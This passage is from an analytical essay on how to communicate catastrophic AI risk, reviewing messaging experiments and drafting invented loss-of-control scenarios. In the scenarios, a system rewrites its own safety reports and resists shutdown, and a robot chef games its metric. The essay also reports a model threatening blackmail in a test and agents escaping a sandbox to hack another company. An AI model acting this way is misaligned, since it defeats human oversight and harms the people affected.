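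Volcanoes are a closer comparison, since large eruptions are rare and failing to warn of one can be disastrous. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that people later judged a 1976 evacuation at La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified, although the expected eruption never came, while officials who failed to warn before eruptions in Colombia, Japan and New Zealand faced lasting criticism. Susan Joslyn told a reporter that weather forecasters also accept more false alarms than misses, because a miss can kill so many people (The Week's *The problem with crying wolf about the weather*). But the people near La Soufrière could see that they lived beside a volcano. And if the size of the possible loss were enough to excuse any false alarm, it would excuse a warning about anything. One of the LessWrong commenters noted that people hear "it's unlikely, but think how bad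 it would be" all the time and have learned to ignore it.

Audiences also hold other people's false alarms against a speaker, who can't undo those alarms by phrasing a new warning about AI carefully. An 80-year-old commenter on Althouse's blog recalled predictions that nuclear bombs would destroy the Earth and that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and observed that humanity is still here.

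They can avoid adding to the list by giving a probability instead of a certainty and by not tying extinction to a single year, which caused trouble for *AI 2027* when its authors' estimates changed. They can also make smaller predictions that can be checked before any catastrophe. In September Amodei wrote that within six months to a year, AI agents could be capable of taking control of parts of the internet. The word "could" makes his prediction harder to prove wrong, but by the autumn of 2027 outside researchers should be able to say whether agents have anything like that ability, and the public will have a reason to trust his next warning more or less than this one.

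## What do experiments on AI risk messages show?

Experiments can test whether blunt warnings work better than mild ones. Researchers assign different messages to similar people at random, ask everyone the same questions and compare the answers. Several researchers have tested messages about AI in roughly this way, though some left out the comparison group. One of the most careful tests is about a subject other than AI risk, but it deals with the same difficulty of getting people to care about something that has never happened to them.

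### Making a distant danger feel close

That test appeared in October 2026 in *The As-If Machine*, for which Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built software that helps people write a story about their own lives after something has gone wrong. Participants answer questions about their circumstances, and the program uses the answers to write an opening. They then continue the story themselves. Whenever they pause, the program suggests a few more words, which they can accept or ignore.

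One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding. The main group used the software to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. The other experiment, with 894 people, was about an attack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Each experiment also had two comparison groups. One read a story on the same broad subject, such as a scenario from a NATO workshop on satellite attacks. The other used the software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

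The table gives the software's effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 means the average person who wrote a story felt closer to the danger than about 64% of those who read one.

| Outcome | Compared with reading a story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: feels close to me | 0.36 | 0.80 |
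| Science funding: support for it | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite attack: feels close to me | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite attack: support for protection | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The stories made both dangers feel closer by almost the same amount, but only the satellite stories did much to change what people wanted the government to do. Ashkinaze and colleagues think that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years. People who knew little about a subject also tended to change their views more. If this explanation is right, catastrophic AI risk may be getting harder to campaign on. A few years ago, most people had no firm opinion about it, as with satellite security. Since September 2026 it has been covered widely in the news, and some voters connect it with one party.

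A scenario's details can evidently put off some of the audience and still leave the story persuasive on average. The 14-month wait was among the things participants praised most often and also among those they complained about most often. It helped some people picture the harm and gave others a specific claim to reject. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet this was the experiment that changed more opinions.

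Some participants became so absorbed in their own troubles that they forgot about the policy. About 13% of the complaints in the science experiment were of this kind. Somebody who imagines an AI system locking them out of their bank account might likewise worry about their savings rather than about who controls the system.

The method may not work for extinction. The satellite stories worked partly by showing people how much they depend on satellites, for example to pay by card. A story about losing control of AI could likewise show people how much they depend on hospitals and banks, but nothing in everyday life is comparable to everybody dying. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the software could also make an exaggerated or invented danger feel close.

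An earlier experiment did use stories about AI, though mostly about ordinary harms. Tabi Ward led it for an honours thesis, and *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* (2024) describes the results. Each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one story on a subject such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some versions followed a single victim, and others gave statistics about many. Every story raised concern, and those with a single victim raised it slightly more (by 0.06 points on the scale), apparently because readers found them more vivid. One figure caption reverses the vividness result, but the text and statistics both show that the single-victim stories were more vivid.

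The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one that hadn't come from a news report. So a future harm can hold people's attention if it happens to a particular person. But one poisoning is a much smaller harm than the end of civilisation, and a reader moved by the story may still not believe that AI could cause a catastrophe on that scale.

### Frightening pages and human-sounding machines

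Writers on AI often say that a model "thinks" or "wants" something. Critics fear that this makes the systems seem more capable than they are. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether such words change people's opinions. The 815 participants, all US residents, answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI. Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or the recommendation systems that companies such as Netflix use, in either human-like or plain wording.

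A fifth group of 97 people read a packet that Hou and colleagues called "Doomsday". It contained extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The table shows the average change on five-point scales for this group and the two groups that read about language models.

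| Opinion | Doomsday packet | Human-like wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| People may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29 | −0.41 |

The choice of words made little difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for both kinds of AI, the evidence favoured "no effect" on 12 of their 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. If a single article says that an AI "tries" to avoid shutdown, that wording alone probably won't change readers' opinions. Years of such articles might have a larger effect, which a single-session experiment cannot detect.

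The topic of the pages made more difference. The Doomsday readers came to see AI's effect on society more negatively and lost some confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the data. The answers about society were about 147,000 times more probable if the packet had changed people's views than if it hadn't. The factor for safety testing was 37. These factors measure how strong the evidence for a shift is, so a large factor doesn't mean the shift was large.

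In all five groups, agreement with statements about losing control of AI fell after the reading, probably because the statements changed. Before the reading, participants responded to mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they responded to stronger ones, such as that people may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell least among the Doomsday readers, which hints that the packet made them more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been, but Hou and colleagues rightly treat the result as inconclusive. The question about society is more reliable because its wording stayed the same.

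The experiment also included a reading test, and Hou and colleagues kept only people who answered at least seven of its nine multiple-choice questions correctly. Of the 100 people who read the Doomsday packet, 97 passed, so people can evidently take in frightening material. Among those who read about language models, 175 of 200 passed with the human-like wording and 162 of 200 with the plain wording. Perhaps "the model thinks" is easier to follow than a sentence about mechanisms, but the gap could be chance, and there was no such difference for recommendation systems. The test was also easy. One question asked what Microsoft's chatbot Tay had done in 2016, which a person could answer correctly without being able to explain why anybody might lose control of an AI system.

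### When there is nobody to compare with

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues and others. One was that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous survey before and after.

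The main question in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. This overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one after the event and six gave a lower one.

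Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate Kestin's objections. Perhaps the experts had also heard Soares's arguments before and already taken them into account. Ten experts are too few to support either explanation with much confidence.

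The audience was unusually sympathetic. Its members had chosen to attend an evening event about a book that predicts human extinction from AI, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing this risk should be a global priority, compared with 96% afterwards. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker helped to write up the results. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may also have felt, after an hour of warnings, that they were expected to give a higher number. The results are good evidence that Soares can make a sympathetic audience somewhat more worried, but they don't show how a sceptical one would react.

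Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, tested four short texts on 100 Americans. He recruited 80 of them online, and the other 20 were friends and family. Each person read one text, typically for about three minutes. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic AI risk, and about 80% said they were more willing to support regulation. But Wilson didn't measure their views beforehand, so these results rely on people's own accounts of how the text had affected them. His friends and family would also have known which answer would please him.

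His texts are still worth comparing because they resemble the main ways of presenting the risk. One reported what experts think. Another argued that AI takes its goals literally and that almost any goal gives it reasons to gain resources. The third explained superintelligence by analogy, and the fourth told a story in which people gradually lose control. The story raised concern most, averaging 1.88 on Wilson's scale, and the argument about goals raised it least, averaging 1.24. However, each text had only about 25 readers, and if all four worked equally well, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 18% of the time. The results justify a bigger test, but they are too uncertain to be a good reason to prefer stories yet.

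In 2023, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make existential risks better known, tested real articles and videos on 500 Americans and Dutch people. She asked them before and after how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century. According to the Observatory's *Paper Summary*, the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did. She had no comparison group, so some people might have raised their estimates simply because the first question had made them think about the subject.

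### Experts were harder to move

The only one of these tests aimed at specialists found no clear effect. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people who work on AI or study it at an advanced level. He got 111 replies, and 87 people continued past the reading. Each had read one of four texts chosen at random:

- an explanation of the risk by Stuart Russell;
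- a well-known warning about technology by Bill Joy;
- a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner;
- a Wired article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

Before and after, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Concern rose a little, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the dramatic scenario raised it no more than the Wired article did. Field thinks this may be because experts hold firm and coherent world-views, with some seeing AI as a tool that people control and others as an agent that people may not control.

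That may be so, but Field's experiment was too small to show it. With about 22 people per text, two texts would have to differ by roughly 0.85 standard deviations for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ashkinaze and colleagues planned their experiments to detect a difference of 0.23. Field's experiment would probably have failed to detect most of the effects in their table.

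The experts found Russell's text the most convincing. When Field asked what was wrong with the readings, one replied, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." This is only one person's opinion, but it suggests that dramatic stories may not persuade machine learning experts.

Field also suggests that experts may be sceptical because they don't know the arguments. The paperclip story's point about resources and shutdown is known as "instrumental convergence", and about 63% of his experts had at most heard of the term. Those who knew it better were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate the catastrophic risks, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The causation may also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. If ignorance were the main obstacle,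 a clear explanation by Russell should have changed some minds, and there is no good sign that it did.

### Extinction, or jobs and children?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, November 2025), written by a group of campaigners and researchers, argues that people who fear extinction from AI should mostly talk to the public about something else. It gives three psychological reasons: people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes overwhelming, and pay most attention to things that affect their own lives. All three are plausible, but Trippenbach and colleagues admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies work this way for AI.

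An experiment in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Jobs ranked first, children second and extinction last. Extinction was last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

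This method is good at ranking messages, but it can't show whether any of them works. The ranking could be the same whether all 18 messages would get people to sign or none would. When the group's own surveys simply asked people about their concerns, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. In the polls it cites on losing control of AI, about 60% were concerned. People seem to be about equally worried about all three, but they put extinction last when they have to choose.

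Although jobs was the winning theme, people in focus groups who cared deeply about their jobs rarely saw this as a reason for political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The wording of individual messages also affected the results. One odd sentence about an AI therapist lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. Each theme had only three messages, so better writing might have raised the score for extinction.

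Trippenbach and colleagues pointed out that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not mobilised the public. Events in September 2026 count against the strongest version of their argument, because Jacob Coxon's thread then drew a huge audience and alarmed Congress. However, alarming politicians is not the same as starting a mass movement, and the thread followed a real break-in that made the danger seem nearer. Josh Hawley's liability proposal, which mentions hospitals and banks, is the kind of message Trippenbach and colleagues recommend.

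They hope that laws passed because of present harms will also protect people from catastrophe. Public anger over chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, might lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits and whistleblower protection. They concede that it might instead lead only to age limits on chatbots. That would barely help a campaigner who wants to ban superintelligence. Campaigners who talk about jobs while privately expecting extinction would also invite the complaint that Coxon made about the industry.

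Other critics want less talk of extinction because they think it distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial, from around the time of the 2023 British AI summit, with the message that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Researchers can test whether talk of extinction does draw people's attention away from present harms.

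*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. People saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms such as bias. In every case, people were much more worried about the present harms.

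This is by far the largest of the experiments, and it is strong evidence that ordinary readers can hold both worries at once. On social media, Emma Hoes called the catastrophic worry "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary by someone who takes the risk seriously, objects to the phrase but adds that any bias she had was against the result she got.

Newspaper readers can worry about two risks at once, but ministers' time and research budgets are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Critics who complain about distraction often mean this diversion of resources, so Hoes and Gilardi have answered only the part of their complaint that is about public concern.

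Their results agree with those of Trippenbach and colleagues more than the two titles suggest. Both found that people care more about present harms, and neither found that mentioning extinction reduces concern about other harms. A speaker could therefore talk about both. However, no participant in either study saw both in the same message, and a speech that moves from job losses to extinction might seem to change the subject.

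### Why some people rejected the comparison

The 2023 Statement on AI Risk listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample why they agreed or disagreed, and sorted the reasons given by the 31% who disagreed. Some people gave more than one reason.

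| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| People will control AI | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 3% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

The last row is surprising because people in September 2026 wanted to know how software without a body could kill anyone, yet only two people in 2023 raised this objection. The statement may have steered respondents towards other objections, since it places AI alongside nuclear war and readers will consider whether it belongs there. Still, the answers suggest that a better account of how AI could kill people would not address most of these objections, such as the belief that climate change will kill us first.

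Comparing AI with nuclear war conveys how serious the speaker thinks the danger is, but it also invites the audience to rank the two. Several people said that AI deserved attention, but not as much as nuclear war. Rethink Priorities notes that such people might still support action to reduce the risk. A speaker who wants their support could leave out the comparison without losing much.

The "not yet" objection needs a different response. Many people seemed to think that if AI can't cause a catastrophe today, there is no need to worry about it now. One said that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably. Another had written a paper in 1984 about how dangerous AI was, and noted that we were all still here. AI has improved since these comments were made, which has probably weakened the Siri objection, but every year without a catastrophe strengthens the other one. Anyone explaining the risk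 has to say why preparation can't wait, as an engineer would explain that a flood wall takes years to build.

### Public opinion at the end of 2026

An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one. It also cited a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

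These numbers make it hard to believe Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that much of the population may be unable to engage with the idea of extinction. But their main point was that people have other priorities. In their 2025 surveys, people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Someone can tell a pollster that AI might threaten human survival and still base their vote on petrol prices. A question that mentions only AI can't show how much it matters to people compared with other issues.

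The difference between 73% and the 59% from 2023 also doesn't show that fear has grown by 14 points, because the questions were different. Even identical questions can get different results. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence that got 59% agreement in the Rethink Priorities poll. Fear may well have grown, but these polls don't measure by how much. Nor can they show which messages caused any increase, because Americans had heard about the Hugging Face break-in, data centres, lost jobs and Coxon within a few months.

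### More concerned, but better informed?

Nearly all these researchers measured concern or support for action, and several treated an increase as a success. Georgiadis counted a video as effective for anyone whose estimate of the chance of extinction went up. A commenter on the summary of her work objected to measuring success by how many more people "now have a new nightmare". The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, which made people less accurate if the true chance is 5% and more accurate if it is 50%, and nobody knows the true chance.

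Researchers could test whether a message leaves people with accurate beliefs on questions that have answers. Some people who rejected the 2023 statement thought that AI can only do what it is programmed to do. A good explanation should correct that belief, whether or not it makes readers more afraid, and should leave them knowing that experts disagree. A message that raised concern by implying that all experts expect extinction would do well in most of these experiments.

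Researchers have paid even less attention to understanding. Hou and colleagues checked that people had read the pages, and Field asked experts which terms they knew. None of these researchers asked participants to explain in their own words how AI could lead to a catastrophe, so we can't tell whether people who became more worried had followed the argument or had just noticed that somebody important was frightened. Wilson's text about expert opinion, for example, would work even if readers understood nothing else.

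Many of the people who ran the tests want the public to be more worried, which affects what they chose to test, though it doesn't make their figures wrong. None of them gave one group a sceptic's case against the risk, such as Steven Pinker's, and another a warning of the same length. Hoes and Gilardi came closest with their headlines about AI's benefits, but a person can believe that AI will cure diseases and still think it might kill everyone.

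None of the experiments included a follow-up to see whether the measured effects lasted. The summary of Georgiadis's work cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but the climate film's viewers in Norwich had lost most of their urgency within a month. It is probably too late to find out for the readings that Hou and colleagues used. Their participants took part between January and May 2026 and have since lived through the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's thread, so a follow-up survey could hardly separate the effect of reading eight pages from that of everything they have heard since.

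## How can one scenario be told in plain words without becoming inaccurate?

The experiments on AI messages mostly measured concern, so they are little help in writing a clear account of how a catastrophe could happen. Psychologists have studied clear writing more directly, using texts about medicine, climate change and new technology. Plain words make a text easier to follow, and in many of these experiments they also made it more believable, even when its claims were made up. A writer who simplifies a risk scenario therefore needs a way to check its accuracy other than whether readers believe it.

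### Hard words put readers off

Hillary Shulman and her colleagues had 650 American adults read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. Some read that a surgical robot works through "motion scaling and tremor reduction", while others read that its programming helps it move more precisely and shake less. Half of those who got the jargon could see a definition by hovering over a term. Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020) reports that jargon left people less interested in science and less confident about discussing it, even when they could see definitions. Shulman thinks difficult words make readers feel that a text isn't meant for them.

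*Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper about the same participants, reports that people rated the text's ease of reading at an average of 4.57 out of 7 with jargon and 5.27 without it. Definitions made no clear difference. People who found the text harder also resisted it more, for instance by rating it as less credible, and they saw the technologies as riskier. A reader who struggles with a warning about AI might therefore reject the message and still come away feeling that AI is dangerous.

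The finding about definitions comes from paragraphs with ten technical terms in three sentences, where readers had to go looking for the meanings. Bullock and colleagues also didn't measure whether people understood the text. Their results are a good reason not to attach a glossary to a page full of jargon, but only weak evidence against explaining "superintelligence" once, in passing, and then using the word. Writers can often drop technical terms altogether. For example, "Misaligned agents may resist correction owing to instrumental convergence" can become "A system with the wrong goal has a reason to stop people from changing it."

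Rewriting a sentence in plain words can also expose a gap in the reasoning. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some of the explanations were circular, for example that crushed candy gives off light because crushing candy can produce light. Adding a phrase about colliding "charged leptons" raised people's satisfaction with circular explanations by an average of 0.68 points, although it didn't make them easier to understand. Even invented words had this effect. Readers apparently noticed the gap in the plain version and assumed that the jargon filled it. Adding jargon to an already complete explanation didn't make it more satisfying.

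Jargon can also hide a circular explanation in a warning about AI. In plain words, "A superintelligence would be dangerous because of its misaligned instrumental goals" means that a very capable machine would be dangerous because it would have dangerous goals. Readers of the plain version can see that the reason is missing. When Cruz and Lombrozo asked people to write their own explanations, their satisfaction with circular, jargon-filled explanations fell by 0.42 points. A writer can test a draft in a similar way by asking a friend to explain it back without the technical terms.

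### Easy words can persuade too well

Simplified science writing can make readers overconfident. Fradera (2017), in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, describes an experiment by Lisa Scharrer and colleagues in which 73 Germans read real articles about medical research. Each person read two written for experts and two from the popular press, such as the tabloid *Bild*. People found both kinds credible, but they agreed more with the claims in the popular articles. After reading those, they were also more confident that they understood the issue and felt less need to consult an expert. Psychologists call this the easiness effect. Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* treats the result cautiously because the sample was small, the effect was moderate and all the claims were about health.

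Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, then gave easy and difficult texts to 43 students who already firmly believed that humans are causing climate change. Some texts supported that belief, and others attributed climate change to the sun or the Earth's orbit. The table shows average answers on seven-point scales.

| | Fits their belief, easy | Fits their belief, difficult | Contradicts it, easy | Contradicts it, difficult |
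|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Wish to consult an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

Easy wording made a clear difference only when the text agreed with what the students already thought. The small differences in the last two columns could be chance. The claims they resisted were also wrong, so they may have been relying on knowledge and not just loyalty to a belief. If the pattern holds for AI, a simple warning or reassurance will mostly persuade people who already agree with it.

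The effect also appears in video. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, showed 179 students animated summaries of psychological research, each about two minutes long. Students who saw plain-language versions rated the research 5.16 out of 7 for credibility, compared with 4.56 for those who saw versions based on the scientific abstracts. Some students had first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining the easiness effect and how to resist it, but this made no detectable difference.

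In the largest of these studies, *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025) tested 1,192 people and could not reproduce the overconfidence. Readers did think that writers who avoided jargon were more honest and better intentioned. So it is uncertain how often easy writing makes people overconfident, and the risk is no reason to make writing harder to read.

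Still, in several of the experiments that found an easiness effect, the researchers had invented the claims. Salzmann and colleagues also describe a study of false but plausible claims, in which easy texts persuaded people more than difficult ones, even when a label said that fact-checkers disputed the claims. If easy wording can help a false claim as much as a true one, readers' belief in an AI scenario they can follow is not evidence that the scenario is sound.

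### One scenario in four versions

Five questions can help a writer check a simplified scenario:

1. Does it define its terms?
2. Does each step follow from the last?
3. Does it separate what people have observed, what they expect and what the writer has imagined?
4. Does it admit uncertainty?
5. Does it say what would show it wrong?

In one scenario, a company lets AI agents do most of its research and can no longer check them. Four invented versions of this scenario follow, each about 100 words long. The first is written as numbered premises.

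> An AI company will let AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, do most of its research. The agents will work faster than people can check. Agents that nobody checks may build a superintelligence with goals the company did not intend. A superintelligence is an AI that is far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. This one would resist correction, because correction would stop it from reaching its goals. If it also runs services that society depends on, people will be unable to stop it. People could therefore permanently lose control of AI.

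The cartoon moves the problem to a restaurant.

> A restaurant owner buys a robot chef, which designs a better chef, which designs a better one. The owner used to taste every dish, but the kitchen now makes ten thousand a night, so he counts the empty plates instead. The newest chef has learned that it is judged by empty plates, and it scrapes the food into the bin. The owner decides to switch it off, but it has changed the locks because it can't empty plates if it is switched off. By now it cooks for the whole town, and nobody else remembers how to cook.

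The story has dates and people.

> In March 2028 an AI company called Larkfield hands most of its research to 40,000 AI agents. By June they produce more in a night than the staff can read in a year. In September they finish Wren, a system that outperforms people at almost everything, and it passes every safety test. By Christmas, hospitals, banks and power companies rely on it. In February an engineer, Ana Ruiz, discovers that Wren has been rewriting its own safety reports. She asks the directors to shut it down. They learn that three countries would lose power if they did, so they vote to wait a week, and nobody gets another chance to vote.

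The last version is a plain chain of causes.

> Many programmers now supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. AI companies will probably hand most of their research to agents too, because agents work faster, and the staff will struggle to check it all. The agents might then build a system far more capable than people, with goals nobody intended. The system would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't reach its goals once it was off. If hospitals and banks depended on it by then, people might be unable to switch it off at all. Nobody knows how likely this is. If companies planted errors in the agents' work and their staff kept catching them, there would be less reason to worry.

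| | Premises | Restaurant | Dated story | Chain of causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defines its terms? | Yes | Has none to define | No, "AI agents" goes unexplained | Yes |
| Does each step follow? | Not the last one | Yes, for a restaurant | Until the last line | Mostly, but it gives no reason for the unintended goals |
| Separates observed, expected and imagined? | No | Obviously all imagined | No | Yes, with "now", "will probably" and "might" |
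| Admits uncertainty? | Only with "may" and "could" | No | No | Yes, without a number |
| Says what would show it wrong? | No, though a critic can attack any premise | No | Only through its dates | Yes, a test with planted errors |

### What each version gains and loses

The numbered premises make mistakes easy to find. The fifth begins with "if", and no earlier premise establishes that anyone will let the system run important services, so the conclusion doesn't follow until the writer adds that premise. A reader can also put a probability on each premise, as Joseph Carlsmith did with his six. But the list gives readers who don't already care about AI very little reason to finish it.

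Most people could retell the restaurant story. Unlike the paperclip maximizer, which is ordered to make paperclips, the chef gets its goal from what the owner measures, which is closer to how developers train AI. Listeners may object that the owner could cut off the gas, or that hungry customers would complain on the first night. The second objection is serious, because people who use AI products also notice when something is wrong, and their complaints are a check that doesn't depend on the company's own measurements. A speaker should add that the plates stand for scores in training and tests, or listeners may conclude that the owner only needed to count something else.

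The Larkfield story is the best at explaining why nobody uses the off switch. The directors have a bad choice and little time to make it. But everything in the story sounds equally certain, so a reader can't tell that delegating work to agents is already common and that the directors' vote is made up. A viewer of *The Day After Tomorrow* in Norwich had the same complaint about that film. One sentence at the start would help: "Companies really do use AI agents, but the rest of this story is invented." The last line is also misleading, because it sounds final but doesn't explain what Wren did during the week.

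The chain of causes does best on the five questions, partly because cautious writing scores well on them. The versions with Ana Ruiz or the chef would do better on a sixth question, whether anyone would remember the text a week later. The chain is also easy to skim, and a hurried reader may miss the change from "now" to "will probably" to "might", which separates its evidence from its guesses.

Each of those words needs support. "Now" rests on reports like Singal's that a large and growing share of programmers supervise agents instead of programming. "Will probably" is a forecast. According to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, one of Dario Amodei's two reasons for growing more worried was that AI may soon improve itself without human help. A chief executive's worry is some evidence about where his industry is heading, but it doesn't show that staff will be unable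 to check the results. The part of the scenario that follows "might" is imagined.

A definition can also assume the conclusion. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that are powerful enough to outcompete humanity and "which no human can control". Under this definition, nobody could control a superintelligence, however good the safety research was, and the question would be whether anyone will build one. Defining superintelligence by what it can do leaves open whether people could control it, so the rest of the explanation can argue that they couldn't.

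Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests testing such warnings by replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and noticing how much more plausible the claim becomes. The test works well on a bare assertion that superintelligence will destroy us, which gives no more reason to expect one outcome than the other. It works less well when the warning spells out the chain of causes, because a system that nobody can check or switch off isn't an obvious route to saving humanity.

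The same five questions should be asked of reassurances. One reassurance might read, "Companies test their systems, customers abandon products that fail, and AI runs on electricity that people supply. If a system became dangerous, somebody would notice and switch it off." This is as easy to read as the chain of causes and much more comforting. But "somebody would notice" is a prediction stated as a fact, and the passage expresses no uncertainty. A careful sceptic would write "somebody would probably notice" and explain how.

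### Adding a real event

A real event can support one step of a scenario. For the claim that staff will struggle to check their agents, a speaker could use the Hugging Face break-in:

> In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. They broke into another company's systems to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI didn't notice until that company told it.

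The last sentence, from Singal's account, matters most here because it is about oversight. The scale of the incident strengthens the point. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that about 1,200 agents that weren't supposed to communicate used a hidden message board, and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

The short version also leaves out that OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they were running with reduced safeguards. This context weakens the story, because a break-in is less surprising when the agents' task is to hack. A speaker with time for a fourth sentence should include it. Outsiders have also checked only part of the story. According to METR (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week in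 July.

The break-in shows that AI agents can do serious things nobody asked for, and that a leading company can fail to notice. It doesn't show that AI will cause human extinction, because the agents were looking for test answers and were not superintelligent. Sims (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models went rogue and hacked another company*, reports that Hugging Face shut the attack down and found no sign of tampering with its public-facing systems. The incident supports the scenario's step about checking and, to some extent, its step about goals. The end of the scenario, where people can't stop the system, is still speculation.

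Pueyo (2026), in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, asks whether we should be more scared because an AI escaped, or feel safer because we are still alive. Both reactions can be reasonable, because they concern different steps. Suppose someone had thought there was a 50% chance that companies would lose track of their agents, and a 4% chance of catastrophe if they did, which makes 2% overall. If the break-in convinces this person that companies do lose track of their agents, the total doubles to 4%. But Hugging Face stopped the attack, which might also persuade them that such failures are easier to contain than they had thought. If they cut the 4% chance of catastrophe to 2%, the total returns to 2%.

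Someone who was already 90% sure that companies would lose track of their agents would only raise their overall estimate from 3.6% to 4%. A real event is most useful when the audience doubts the step it illustrates. Another story about a careless company adds very little for listeners who already expect AI companies to be careless but can't see how carelessness could end civilisation.

### An advertisement with a missing step

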